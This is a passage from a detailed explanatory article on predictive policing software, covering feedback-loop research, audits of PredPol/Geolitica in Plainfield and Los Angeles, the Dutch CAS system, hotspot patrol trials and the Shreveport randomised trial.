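As a remedy, Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future versions of the model. Liu and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which a model predicts the outcome separately with and without the intervention. That would let the software rank the car park by its 11 expected crimes. But this approach needs examples of similar places without patrols, and a force that always follows the forecast won't have any.

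Computer scientists study such cases as performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A central idea in the paper is a stable model, which still fits the data best after people have acted on its predictions. Stability is weak evidence of benefit, since a crime forecast is perfectly stable if nobody acts on it. Raji and colleagues also note that this framework doesn't specify how a prediction changes the outcome. In policing, the missing part is the deterrent effect of a patrol.

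### When patrols add crimes to the records

Patrols can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because officers find more drugs and knives where they search more. The table above omits this fourth case, in which a crime appears in the records only because of the patrol.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, showed how this could happen with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

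In "To Predict and Serve?" (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crimes to see which grid cells it would have flagged each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. In a second simulation, they increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the data it used for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other cells kept growing.

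The study is a simulation, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum responds to these objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit. The researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on the police data, a check that hardly exists for other offences. Another objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession. The second simulation also doesn't depend on where drug use really happens. If police find extra crime where the software sends them, the data become unrepresentative even if they started out accurate.

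In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Each day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The mix of colours represents the software's estimate of where crime happens.

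If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of either colour is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the 11% rate, because visits lead to discoveries, which lead to more visits.

Ensign and colleagues then added crimes that residents report, which enter the urn wherever the officer is. Their formula for the long-run result shows how much this helps. The table applies it to their own examples, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight:

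| Areas compared | Share of patrols the first area should get | Long-run share, discovered crime only | Long-run share, half reported crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two areas with most drug records | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's top area and a randomly chosen one | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Including reported crime removes most, but not all, of the distortion. The formula assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. When Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn model with PredPol's algorithm, the results varied widely from run to run, and the algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback with reported crime included.

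Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the correction discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. In their simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly each area's true share of crime. A police force could do this without changing the software if its records show which crimes officers discovered themselves. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if reporting is uneven.

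Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) reply in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. Any feedback loop would then lead police towards places where people call for help. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but their argument holds for burglary, because officers on patrol rarely find a burglary that the victim wouldn't have reported. The assumption of 20% more recorded crime is therefore much less plausible for burglary than for drugs.

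The Los Angeles experiment also shows why the choice of crimes matters. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. Arrests per crime were similar or lower, and the ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ detectably. The software didn't learn from arrests. If it had, the extra arrests would have made its boxes look even riskier. Because the experiment compared two ways of choosing boxes, Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the arrests themselves were biased.

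Victims' reports are biased even without a feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, then removed some of the crimes to match each district's reporting rate. The forecasts placed too few hotspots in districts where people report less, regardless of how much crime actually occurred there.

The two effects of patrol can also cancel out in recorded crime. If patrols prevent two assaults in a cell and officers record two more drug offences there, the total doesn't change. A force that trains its software on all recorded crime would see no sign that the patrols had done anything.

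### A simulation of Baltimore

Most of this research tests forecasting software without checking whether an ordinary hotspot map has the same problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for Baltimore. It simulates 300 days starting in January 2019 using PredPol's algorithm, a heat map of the last month's crime and a heat map of at least a year of crime records.

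Each day, a method assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes on average. Detected crimes went into the next day's data. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and reporting by residents (none or a 40% chance of reporting each crime).

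PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios. In six of them, it also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police numbers relative to crime. But its distribution of police between neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, while the one-year heat map's did so in three. On the last day, the one-year map detected the most crime in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues suggest that PredPol could end up less fair in a longer simulation, but they didn't run one.

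The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its targeting shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. With all crimes, it shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. The Oakland result therefore can't be assumed to apply to other cities or other types of crime. A police force that goes back to an ordinary heat map doesn't escape the feedback loop.

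The simulation has important limits, most of which Semsar and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the police database as a complete record of crime and uses one reporting rate for every neighbourhood. Its patrols detect crime but never prevent any, so the study covers how detecting crime can confirm a forecast, but not how preventing crime can make the forecast wrong. The study defines "accuracy" as the share of crimes that officers detect, which depends on how many officers go to each neighbourhood as well as on the forecast.

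### Judging forecasts by what police do with them

Raji and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure whether a tool changes decisions and outcomes, as well as whether it predicts accurately. They recommend measuring the tool's effect on decisions separately from the effect of those decisions on outcomes. This would help a police force see whether to fix its forecasts, patrol schedule or tactics.

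In other fields, the benefit of a prediction has depended on what people did with it. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak effects or none. In a third case, caseworkers largely ignored software recommendations for helping jobseekers.

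The people using the forecasts can also change the result of an experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates different experimental designs with data from an earlier experiment with judges, and examines how the judges' decisions and the estimated effect would change. Raji and colleagues also warn that frequent alerts can tire users and that visible mistakes can lead them to dismiss a tool. Mohler and Porter saw the same risk in false alarms.

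A police force could measure the effect of its patrols while still using the forecasts by leaving a random half of the flagged boxes to ordinary policing each shift. Crime in those boxes would show how accurate the forecast is, and the difference in crime between the two halves would show how much the extra patrols prevent, apart from any spillover. In a division like Southwest, if patrols deterred 31% of crime in the boxes, the force would need about two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

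## Checks of predictions made by systems in use

When police act on a forecast and no crime is reported, outsiders can't tell from crime reports whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, is a rare exception because its police bought forecasts and then ignored them. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 article by the non-profit technology newsroom The Markup, compared those forecasts with the city's crime reports.

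### The Plainfield analysis

The forecasts came from Geolitica, formerly PredPol. The company had left predictions for dozens of police departments on an unprotected server, and The Markup's reporters found a link to the server on the Los Angeles police website. Plainfield's police supplied their crime reports and patrol records.

From 25 February to 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, or 80 a day. Each specified a type of crime, a box about 500 feet across and one of four overlapping daily patrol shifts of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The Markup dropped 129 predictions because an officer had visited the box during the shift, which left 23,631.

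A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the same type occurred in the box during the shift and someone later reported it. The Markup enlarged every box to 600 feet across, because the company's boxes were slightly irregular and some addresses in the reports were vague. This increased the area by 44% and could only have raised the software's measured accuracy. Other features of the data may have lowered it. Plainfield records only the most serious offence in an incident, so a burglary that ended in a murder appears as a murder. Burglaries are also hard to match to a shift, because people who come home to one often can't say when it happened.

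Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime, a success rate below half a percent.

| Type of crime | Predictions made | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,766 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Car theft and gun crime | 7,853 | 81 | 6 | not published |
| All | 23,760 | 336 | 34 | under 0.5% |

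The Markup did not publish the third row, which is the totals minus the first two rows. In the first row, 32 predictions matched only 20 crimes, because some predictions covered the same place at the same time.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. If so, the Plainfield results are weak evidence about the forecasts that SoundThinking sells now.

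### How low is half a percent?

The success rate is the forecasts' precision. Recall was much higher, at 10% (34 of 336 crimes). These data are not enough to calculate an AUC, because the company's reports list only the flagged boxes and give no scores for the rest of the city.

Even a perfect forecast would have had low precision, because Plainfield got 80 predictions a day and had only about 1.1 crimes of these types. If every crime had matched one prediction, 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. Overlapping shifts could have raised this to nearly 3%, since one crime could match more than one prediction. The other 37 police departments in The Markup's data got a median of 107 predictions a day, and Niles, Illinois, with about half of Plainfield's population, got 231.

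Unreported crime lowers measured precision too. The Markup cites a federal survey in which only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If the unreported robberies and assaults followed the same pattern as the reported ones, about 1.4% of those predictions would have been right instead of 0.6%.

A fairer yardstick is what other ways of choosing the boxes would have scored. Random boxes are the easiest case. Plainfield covers 5.96 square miles, or about 166 million square feet, and an enlarged box covers 0.36 million. The study period had 7,128 hours and a shift has 11.25. For robbery and aggravated assault, a random box would therefore be right about

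$$139 \times \frac{0.36}{166} \times \frac{11.25}{7{,}128} \approx 0.05\%$$

of the time. The 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of these crimes would have produced about 2.7 matches if the boxes had been random. The software's boxes produced 32, or 20 if each crime counts once.

Geolitica's predictions matched eight burglaries, while random boxes would have matched about four, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 20. The Markup's conclusion that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" is fair for burglary. It is wrong for robbery and assault, where the predictions matched at least seven times as many crimes as random boxes would have.

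Random guessing is easy to beat, though, so a comparison with a simple map of past crime counts matters more. A Seattle study cited by The Markup found that 4.5% of the city's blocks had half of all reported crime over 14 years, about 11 times the average per block. If robberies in Plainfield were equally concentrated and a count map found the right blocks, about 0.5% of its boxes would have been right, close to the software's 0.6%. This is only a rough guess. The Seattle figure covers all types of crime, and the researchers identified the blocks after the crime had happened. On the other hand, the software flagged only about five boxes per shift for robbery and assault, and a map limited to the few worst places might do better than 0.5%.

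Anyone could test this guess, since The Markup published its code and the predictions, crime reports and patrol records. The crime reports begin in the same week as the predictions, so mapping the previous year's crime would also require the police's records for 2017.

### The same precision in a successful test

Mohler and colleagues ran a silent test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. The algorithm chose 4,680 boxes (20 for each of two shifts on 117 days) and had 46 hits, so about 1% of its boxes were right. The analyst had 20 hits, and the researchers calculated that boxes chosen at random would contain 1% of the division's crime, or about ten crimes.

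| | Boxes checked | Share that were right | Share for random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, algorithm | 4,680 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Southwest, analyst | 4,680 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Plainfield, robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Plainfield, burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Mohler and colleagues reported the first result as 2.2 times the accuracy of a trained analyst, and the third contributed to a headline that included the word "terrible". In both cases, at least 99% of the software's prediction boxes were wrong.

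The rows are not quite comparable, because any of three property crimes counted as a hit in Los Angeles, while in Plainfield the type had to match. Southwest also had over eight of its target crimes a day in an area about twice the size of Plainfield, so its boxes had more chances of a hit. But the table suggests that low precision is normal for forecasts of single boxes in single shifts, including in studies that their authors count as successes.

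Part of the problem is that each forecast covers a shift of nearly half a day. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book on police use of data, told The Markup that the forecasts were supposed to put officers in the right place at the right time, which a window that long does not do. The average visit in Plainfield's records lasted about 20 minutes. If robberies are equally likely at any point in the shift, a 20-minute visit to a box flagged for robbery or assault would coincide with one about once in 6,000 visits. Officers who follow such forecasts will almost never catch anyone in the act, so nearly all the benefit has to come from deterrence.

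### Forecasts that nobody followed

Plainfield's officers visited 129 of the 23,760 boxes during the relevant shift, or about one in 184. Officials told The Markup that even these visits were coincidences, because cars on ordinary patrol regularly cross a small city. Because there were almost no directed patrols to distort the score, this test is unusually clean.

Some police cars probably passed through boxes that The Markup counted as unpatrolled. According to its methodology, dispatchers recorded visits when officers radioed in their positions, which would miss a car that drove by without calling. But its article describes an automated system that tagged the cars. Either way, these cars were part of normal policing, which is the right comparison for judging a forecast.

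Police reported no crime in any of the 81 patrolled boxes for burglary, robbery or assault. This is little evidence of deterrence, because at the success rates of the unpatrolled boxes, 81 boxes would have had only about 0.3 crimes in total.

The same patrol records show that the software could hardly have reduced crime in Plainfield. The contract set a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the department rarely used the product, if at all, and that the money might have done more good in its summer mentoring programme. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant as saying that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and that a restaurant robbery happened ten feet from one. Guarino did not know of the robbery, and the reporters could not reach the sergeant, who had retired in 2018.

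It is hard to know how common this was, because few departments could or would show what their officers did. In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an earlier investigation with Gizmodo, only Plainfield out of 38 agencies provided more than a few days of patrol records. For the 11 departments that shared arrest data, reporters compared arrest rates in predicted areas on days with and without a prediction and found that they were the same. None of the 37 agencies other than Plainfield could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. Arrests are a poor measure of a tool meant to deter crime, but a department that regularly sent extra officers to predicted areas would probably have made a few more arrests there.

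Other customers lost interest in the forecasts. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 master's thesis that her officers questioned the method and thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime. By 2022, Geolitica was offering police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and San Ramon chose the cheapest. Only the most expensive included daily guidance on where to patrol.

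### Which neighbourhoods the boxes covered

Forecasts that police did not use can still show where patrols would have gone. *Plainfield, N.J*, a data sheet from The Markup's 2021 investigation, compares the census areas that received the most predictions with the whole city. Latino residents made up 61% of the population in these most-targeted areas and 31% citywide. Households earning under $45,000 made up 35% of households there and 27% citywide. Black residents made up only 12% of the population in the most-targeted areas, compared with 34% citywide and 52% in the least-targeted areas. The investigation's general finding that the software singled out Black and Latino neighbourhoods therefore holds in Plainfield only for Latino ones.

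Some places appeared on the list almost every day. The software flagged one block with public housing on 98% of days, for a total of 944 predictions. Officers learn nothing about timing from a box that is flagged every day. A count map would very likely have flagged the same block.

These figures compare predictions with population. They don't show whether the software sent police to an area more often than its crime justified. Showing that would require crime counts by area and an estimate of how much crime goes unreported in each. In Plainfield, the burden was also hypothetical, since almost no extra patrols came. Where officers do patrol the predicted areas, wrong predictions cause harm beyond wasted time. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders and approved of its ideas, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime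 is destructive because "bad things could happen there".

### The Los Angeles inspector general

The Los Angeles police had far more patrol data than Plainfield. The city police commission's inspector general checked that data in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). At the time, the department used PredPol for car theft and theft from vehicles, and the company provided it for free.

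The department had two main records of the time officers spent in PredPol boxes, and their totals differed widely. One was in software from the data company Palantir and depended on officers entering a code when they reached a box and closing it when they left. The other was PredPol's own and used the location signal from patrol cars. For 2018, Palantir's record had 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area and PredPol's had 901. For Harbor, Palantir's had 9 hours and PredPol's had 373. Palantir's total would be too high if officers forgot to log out and too low if they never logged in.

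The location data also had faults. The box with the most visits in January 2019 (458) contained a police facility, so the system was probably counting officers coming to work. It also recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but the inspector general's staff checked the logs and found that the officers had been answering calls elsewhere for much of that time.

With those caveats, the January data give a fairly detailed picture of how officers used the boxes:

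| Length of visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 minutes to 1 hour | 1,782 | 7% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

Nearly three quarters of the 24,247 visits lasted a minute or less. The inspector general's office believed most of these were officers driving through or past, and it could not tell whether the officers had come because of the forecast. About a third of the boxes had three or fewer visits during the month.

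The visits totaled 1,293 hours, or about 42 hours a day across the city. According to The Markup, Los Angeles received just over 1,000 predictions a day. If January 2019 was a typical month, each prediction got about two and a half minutes of police time in a 12-hour shift, and much of that came from a few long visits that may not have been recorded accurately.

The office concluded that PredPol's effect on communities seemed limited because most visits were so short. Such short visits are also a reason to doubt that PredPol reduced crime much, since a car that passes in 20 seconds may deter someone who sees it but adds little police presence.

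Records from ordinary hotspot programmes can have the same problem. The department's LASER programme sent officers to zones chosen from maps of past gun crime, with no daily forecast. Just over half of the 138,498 hours logged in those zones in 2018 came from cars that were not in service. In three areas, a zone contained a police facility, so cars parked there added hours all day. These three areas may account for up to a third of the citywide total.

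### Audits in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch police used their own forecasting software nationally for ten years. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public list of algorithms, describes how the system divided each police team's area into 125-metre squares. For each square it counted recent crimes of a given type in or near it over 12 weeks, and the known suspects for that type of crime living nearby. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes/no event, turned these counts into a risk for each square and time. Staff combined the resulting map with other police information before recommending where to patrol.

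In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and six, including CAS, failed its basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court found that the police did not check CAS for bias, and it called their response to its findings particularly worrying. A check would have been useful because CAS uses a count of known suspects, and who becomes a known suspect depends partly on whom the police investigate. A square could therefore score higher because officers had paid more attention to the people living there.

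The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. The register attributes this to one of their regular evaluations but does not give its results. After the newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had dropped the system quietly, the MP El Abassi asked the justice minister whether it had ever had clear goals, measurable criteria for success or formal quality standards. His questions are recorded in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, 2026). The minister replied a month later, stressing that CAS gathered no data itself and relied on crimes already reported to the police (Van Weel, 2026, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*). That addresses a worry about surveillance but not whether the police had defined success. If they never did, ten years of use would not have shown them whether the system worked.

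In an earlier evaluation, the Dutch police academy (Politieacademie) studied the national pilot of CAS by following how teams passed on the forecasts, gave orders and experienced the system. Its report, *Predictive policing*, concludes that however good a prediction is, the result depends on what police do with it.

Less information is available for public audit in Britain. Since December 2024, central government departments have had to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools, but police forces are exempt. Jorgensen and colleagues found that forces had published only two such records as of 2025. Under national guidance, forces should check whether a tool affects racial groups differently, but the guidance gives little detail on how to do so. Jorgensen and colleagues report that forces rarely carry out these evaluations or share them. At their workshop of 30 police officers, community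 representatives and academics, all three groups that rated hotspot forecasting called it a medium risk, acceptable only in a specific context and with rigorous checks. The planned national crime map will also need rigorous checks, which no rule currently requires forces to publish.

### Why audits can't count prevented crimes

With good records, auditors can find out whether officers went to the flagged boxes, how often the predictions were right and which neighbourhoods the boxes covered. To count prevented crimes, they would also need to know how much crime the same places would have had without the patrols.

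The Los Angeles inspector general's office tried to assess this by comparing years. In Palantir's record, time spent in PredPol boxes rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, and vehicle crime fell by 3%. The fall could have come from the patrols, a general decline in car crime or chance, and the 41% is itself uncertain because the two records conflict. The office decided not to break the figures down further.

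It did break down the figures for the LASER zones, which show no consistent link between patrol time and violent crime. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime 2% lower. In the fourth quarter, patrol time was 17% lower and violent crime 9% lower. Over the whole year, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. Commanders may also send more cars to a zone because crime there is rising, which would make patrols look harmful even if they helped.

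The office recommended that the department seek independent evaluations of each programme. That October, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the police commission's president, Eileen Decker, asked the inspector general to keep monitoring PredPol so that the commission could judge its effectiveness. The department stopped using the software the following year.

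## Trials of hotspot patrol and the Shreveport trial

Researchers can estimate how many crimes extra police prevent by choosing at random which places get them and comparing those places with the rest. They have run such trials in hotspots since the late 1980s, mostly in places that analysts picked from past crime records without forecasting software. The results indicate how much crime a force can prevent with maps it already has, and forecasting software has to improve on that.

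### Patrol in ordinary hotspots

The best-known trial of hotspot patrol ran for a year in Minneapolis. The criminologists Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose 55 of 110 hotspots, and police roughly doubled patrol there. Their paper *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime “Hot Spots”*, first published in 1995 and reprinted in 2026, reports that calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Observers saw half as much disorder in the hotspots with extra patrol as in the control ones.

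In the summer of 2009, Philadelphia assigned more than 200 officers to foot patrol in 60 small areas with a lot of violent crime. After 12 weeks, these areas had 23% less violent crime than the control areas. Jerry Ratcliffe, who later led the city's predictive policing experiment, and his colleagues estimated that the patrols had prevented 53 violent crimes, after allowing for crime that moved nearby.

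*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, containing 78 separate tests. In every study the control places received routine policing. Of the 78 tests, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime. The average effect was statistically significant but small by the usual convention in psychology, which measures effects in standard deviations.

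That convention suits crime counts badly, because the size of the effect depends on how researchers turn the counts into rates. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, therefore recalculated 60 of the tests with a ratio that uses the counts directly:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{a\,d}{b\,c}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the crimes in the treated places before and after the programme starts, and *c* and *d* are the crimes in the control places before and after. If treated places go from 100 crimes to 80 while control places stay at 100, the ratio is 1.25. The treated places then have 20% less crime than they would have had without the programme, not 25%. Braga and Weisburd describe their average ratio of 1.161 as a 16% reduction, but by this arithmetic it is about 14%. The table shows reductions calculated this way for the averages and some of the randomised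 tests.

| Test | Ratio | Less crime in treated places | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis, doubled patrol | 1.119 | 11% | Yes |
| Philadelphia, foot patrol in 2009 | 1.296 | 23% | Yes |
| Philadelphia, foot patrol in a later trial | 1.051 | 5% | No |
| Philadelphia, focus on known offenders in the later trial | 1.733 | 42% | Yes |
| St Louis, directed patrol only | 0.987 | −1% | No |
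| St Louis, directed patrol with extra enforcement | 1.422 | 30% | Yes |
| Average of 32 randomised tests | 1.118 | 11% | Yes |
| Average of all 60 tests | 1.161 | 14% | Yes |

Extra police in a hotspot usually reduce crime, but by very different amounts. In both St Louis and the later Philadelphia trial, the result depended on what officers did there. Foot patrol reduced crime by 23% in one Philadelphia trial and by 5% in the next. The later trial's estimate is rough because it had only 20 patrolled places and seven controls for each tactic. In Lowell, Massachusetts, police also improved lighting and enforced building codes, and calls to the police fell by nearly 20%, according to R Street.

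The average reduction in crime was larger in the non-randomised tests (about 17%) than in the randomised ones (about 11%). The lower figure is probably the better guide for a police force, because commanders who choose their own hotspots tend to choose them just after a period of unusually high crime, when crime is likely to fall anyway.

### Whether the crime moves

Braga and colleagues found that, in the tests that measured crime near the treated places, it was more likely to fall than to rise. The largest trial suggested the opposite. In 2016, the city of Bogotá and researchers randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Officers visited the patrolled streets about six times a day, for roughly 15 minutes each time, according to *Micro Places*, part of CEBCP's catalogue of policing studies at George Mason University.

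*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that the patrols and services had modest direct effects and that in most cases crime seems to have moved to neighbouring streets. Property crime moved most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. The researchers suggest that a car thief will look for another street, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen elsewhere. Their 2019 working paper also reported suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city.

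In a trial this large, many control streets are around the corner from a patrolled one, a problem that smaller trials can mostly ignore. The patrols look more effective than they are if crime moves to the control streets, and less effective if the benefits spread there. The researchers therefore used the random assignment of patrols to work out how large a difference chance could produce, taking into account how close each street was to a patrolled one.

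The results ruled out a total fall in crime of more than 2% to 3%. About 2% of the city's streets had a quarter of its crime, so patrols that cut crime by a tenth on all of those streets, without displacing any, would have reduced the city's total by only 2.5%. The evidence of displacement is therefore more worrying than the small total fall.

Zens, Díaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* that, in a 2017 version of the Bogotá paper, crime rose more on streets within 250 metres than it fell on the treated streets. They judge the literature as a whole inconclusive. Braga and Weisburd's 14% average describes crime in the treated places, and its 60 tests do not include Bogotá, the largest study of where that crime went.

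This uncertainty matters particularly for forecasting software, which often targets burglary and car crime. Those are the crimes that moved most easily in Bogotá.

### What a forecast has to add

If a force sends extra patrols to the cells its new software flags and finds 11% less crime there than in similar places, the patrols alone could explain the whole difference. The randomised trials above found the same reduction on average.

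To find out whether the software contributed anything, the force would have to give some districts the forecast and others an ordinary hotspot map, with the same patrol hours and tactics in both. The difference in crime between the two groups would then be the effect of the forecast. This effect would almost certainly be much smaller than the effect of patrol, since police in both groups would be patrolling high-crime places.

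In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research on proactive policing. It concluded that there were too few rigorous studies for firm conclusions about crime prediction software or the police tactics that go with it, and that predictive policing remained difficult to distinguish from hotspot policing. This is partly because a hotspot map is itself a forecast that crime will recur where it has occurred before, and partly because officers use either map in much the same way, by patrolling the marked blocks.

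The R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion more recently. It cites a 2024 review in which only six of 161 studies of place-based prediction met the strongest standard of evidence, which required random assignment, a field test and a check for crime displacement.

### The forecasting model in Shreveport

From 4 June to 21 December 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the trial that came closest to a fair comparison of forecasts and hotspot maps. The National Institute of Justice funded it, and RAND, a US research institute, published an evaluation by Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood in 2014. They describe the experiment as the first published randomised trial of predictive policing.

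The department built its own model. Analysts had started with forecasts for whole districts and beats, but decided that officers couldn't act on areas that large. They switched to grid cells 400 feet across, about the size of a city block. For each cell, a logistic regression estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month. The model covered thefts and burglaries from homes and businesses, thefts from vehicles and vehicle thefts, and it used seven inputs:

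- whether people on probation or parole lived in the cell
- property crimes in the last six months
- property crimes in the last 14 days
- property crimes in the same month of the previous year
- emergency calls about disorderly conduct in the last six months
- vandalism in the last six months
- juvenile arrests in the last six months

The department included disorder because it believed in the "broken windows" theory. The map showed cells with an estimated chance of 40% to 60% in orange and those above 60% in red.

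Before the trial, the analysts tested the model on the second half of 2011. Orange and red cells together contained 48% of the property crimes, and red cells alone contained 25%. Including crimes within 400 feet of a red cell raised the red cells' share to 49%, but over a larger area. The 48% is hard to interpret because the department did not publish how much of the city the coloured cells covered or how a count map would have performed in the same months.

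The model was also overconfident. Only 25% of the red cells had a property crime within the month, although the map gave each of them a chance of at least 60%. AUC would not have revealed this error, because it depends only on how the model ranks the cells. But a commander who took these probabilities literally would have expected property crime in more than twice as many red cells as had it.

### How the trial worked

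The Shreveport police department judged that it could run the trial in six of its 13 districts. It put the four with the most crime in one block and randomly chose two of them to receive the forecasts. It put the other two, which had a moderate amount of crime, in a second block and randomly chose one to receive the forecasts. RAND labels the forecast districts A, B and C and the comparison districts D, E and F.

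The two groups had similar property crime over the previous three years. The forecast districts had about 45% more calls about drugs. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only three districts in each group, hardly any difference would have been.

Both groups used overtime for special operations against property crime. In the forecast districts, the grant paid for officers to work in the orange and red cells, and commanders could not call on other such operations. Commanders in the comparison districts could ask for money from a citywide overtime pool or for help from a citywide Crime Response Unit. They used maps of recent crimes to send those officers to places where property crimes had clustered.

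The comparison was not quite ideal, because commanders in the comparison districts reacted to recent clusters instead of using a map of a year or more of past crime. The department's analysts thought the problem had often moved on by the time headquarters spotted a cluster and sent a team. If the forecast districts had done better, the forecast might only have beaten a slow reaction to last month's crime.

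The researchers measured crime across whole districts rather than only in the flagged cells, so a burglary that moved a few streets away would still count. It would be missed only if it moved into another district, which was possible because all six districts were next to each other.

### How far commanders departed from the plan

The analysts carried out their part much as planned. They had intended to run the model weekly but switched to monthly almost immediately because the predicted cells barely changed. From the third month, at the officers' request, they updated the maps daily with recent crimes, suspicious activity, field interviews and recent patrols. This made the maps more useful but the experiment harder to interpret, because the districts using forecasts now had recent crime data too.

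Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the marked cells. The meetings never took place, so each command made its own plan.

| | Districts A and B | District C |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Two, with two officers each | Two, with one officer each |
| Emergency calls | Not answered | Answered |
| Focus | People breaking minor ordinances, especially those with serious records; questions about local property crime | Drugs and truancy |
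| Supervision | A dedicated sergeant | A supervisor with other duties |
| Officer hours over the trial | 4,062 | 1,171 |

In districts A and B, officers stopped people for offences such as walking in the road where there was a pavement, then checked their records. They arrested those with warrants and asked others whether they knew anything about thefts nearby. In district C, officers decided what to do case by case. The district also struggled to find volunteers, partly because other overtime was more attractive and few of the available cars had air conditioning in the Louisiana summer.

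Patrol hours fell sharply in every district after August. Districts A and B lost officers to holidays, illness and injury. In district C, patrols averaged about two officer-hours a day over the last four months. No one gave RAND the explanation that commanders had cut the hours because crime was under control.

### The result

Property crime fell in both groups compared with the same months of 2011:

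| Property crimes per district | Forecast districts | Comparison districts |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2011 | 357.3 | 324.0 |
| June to December 2012 | 317.7 | 300.3 |
| Change | −39.7 (−11%) | −23.7 (−7%) |

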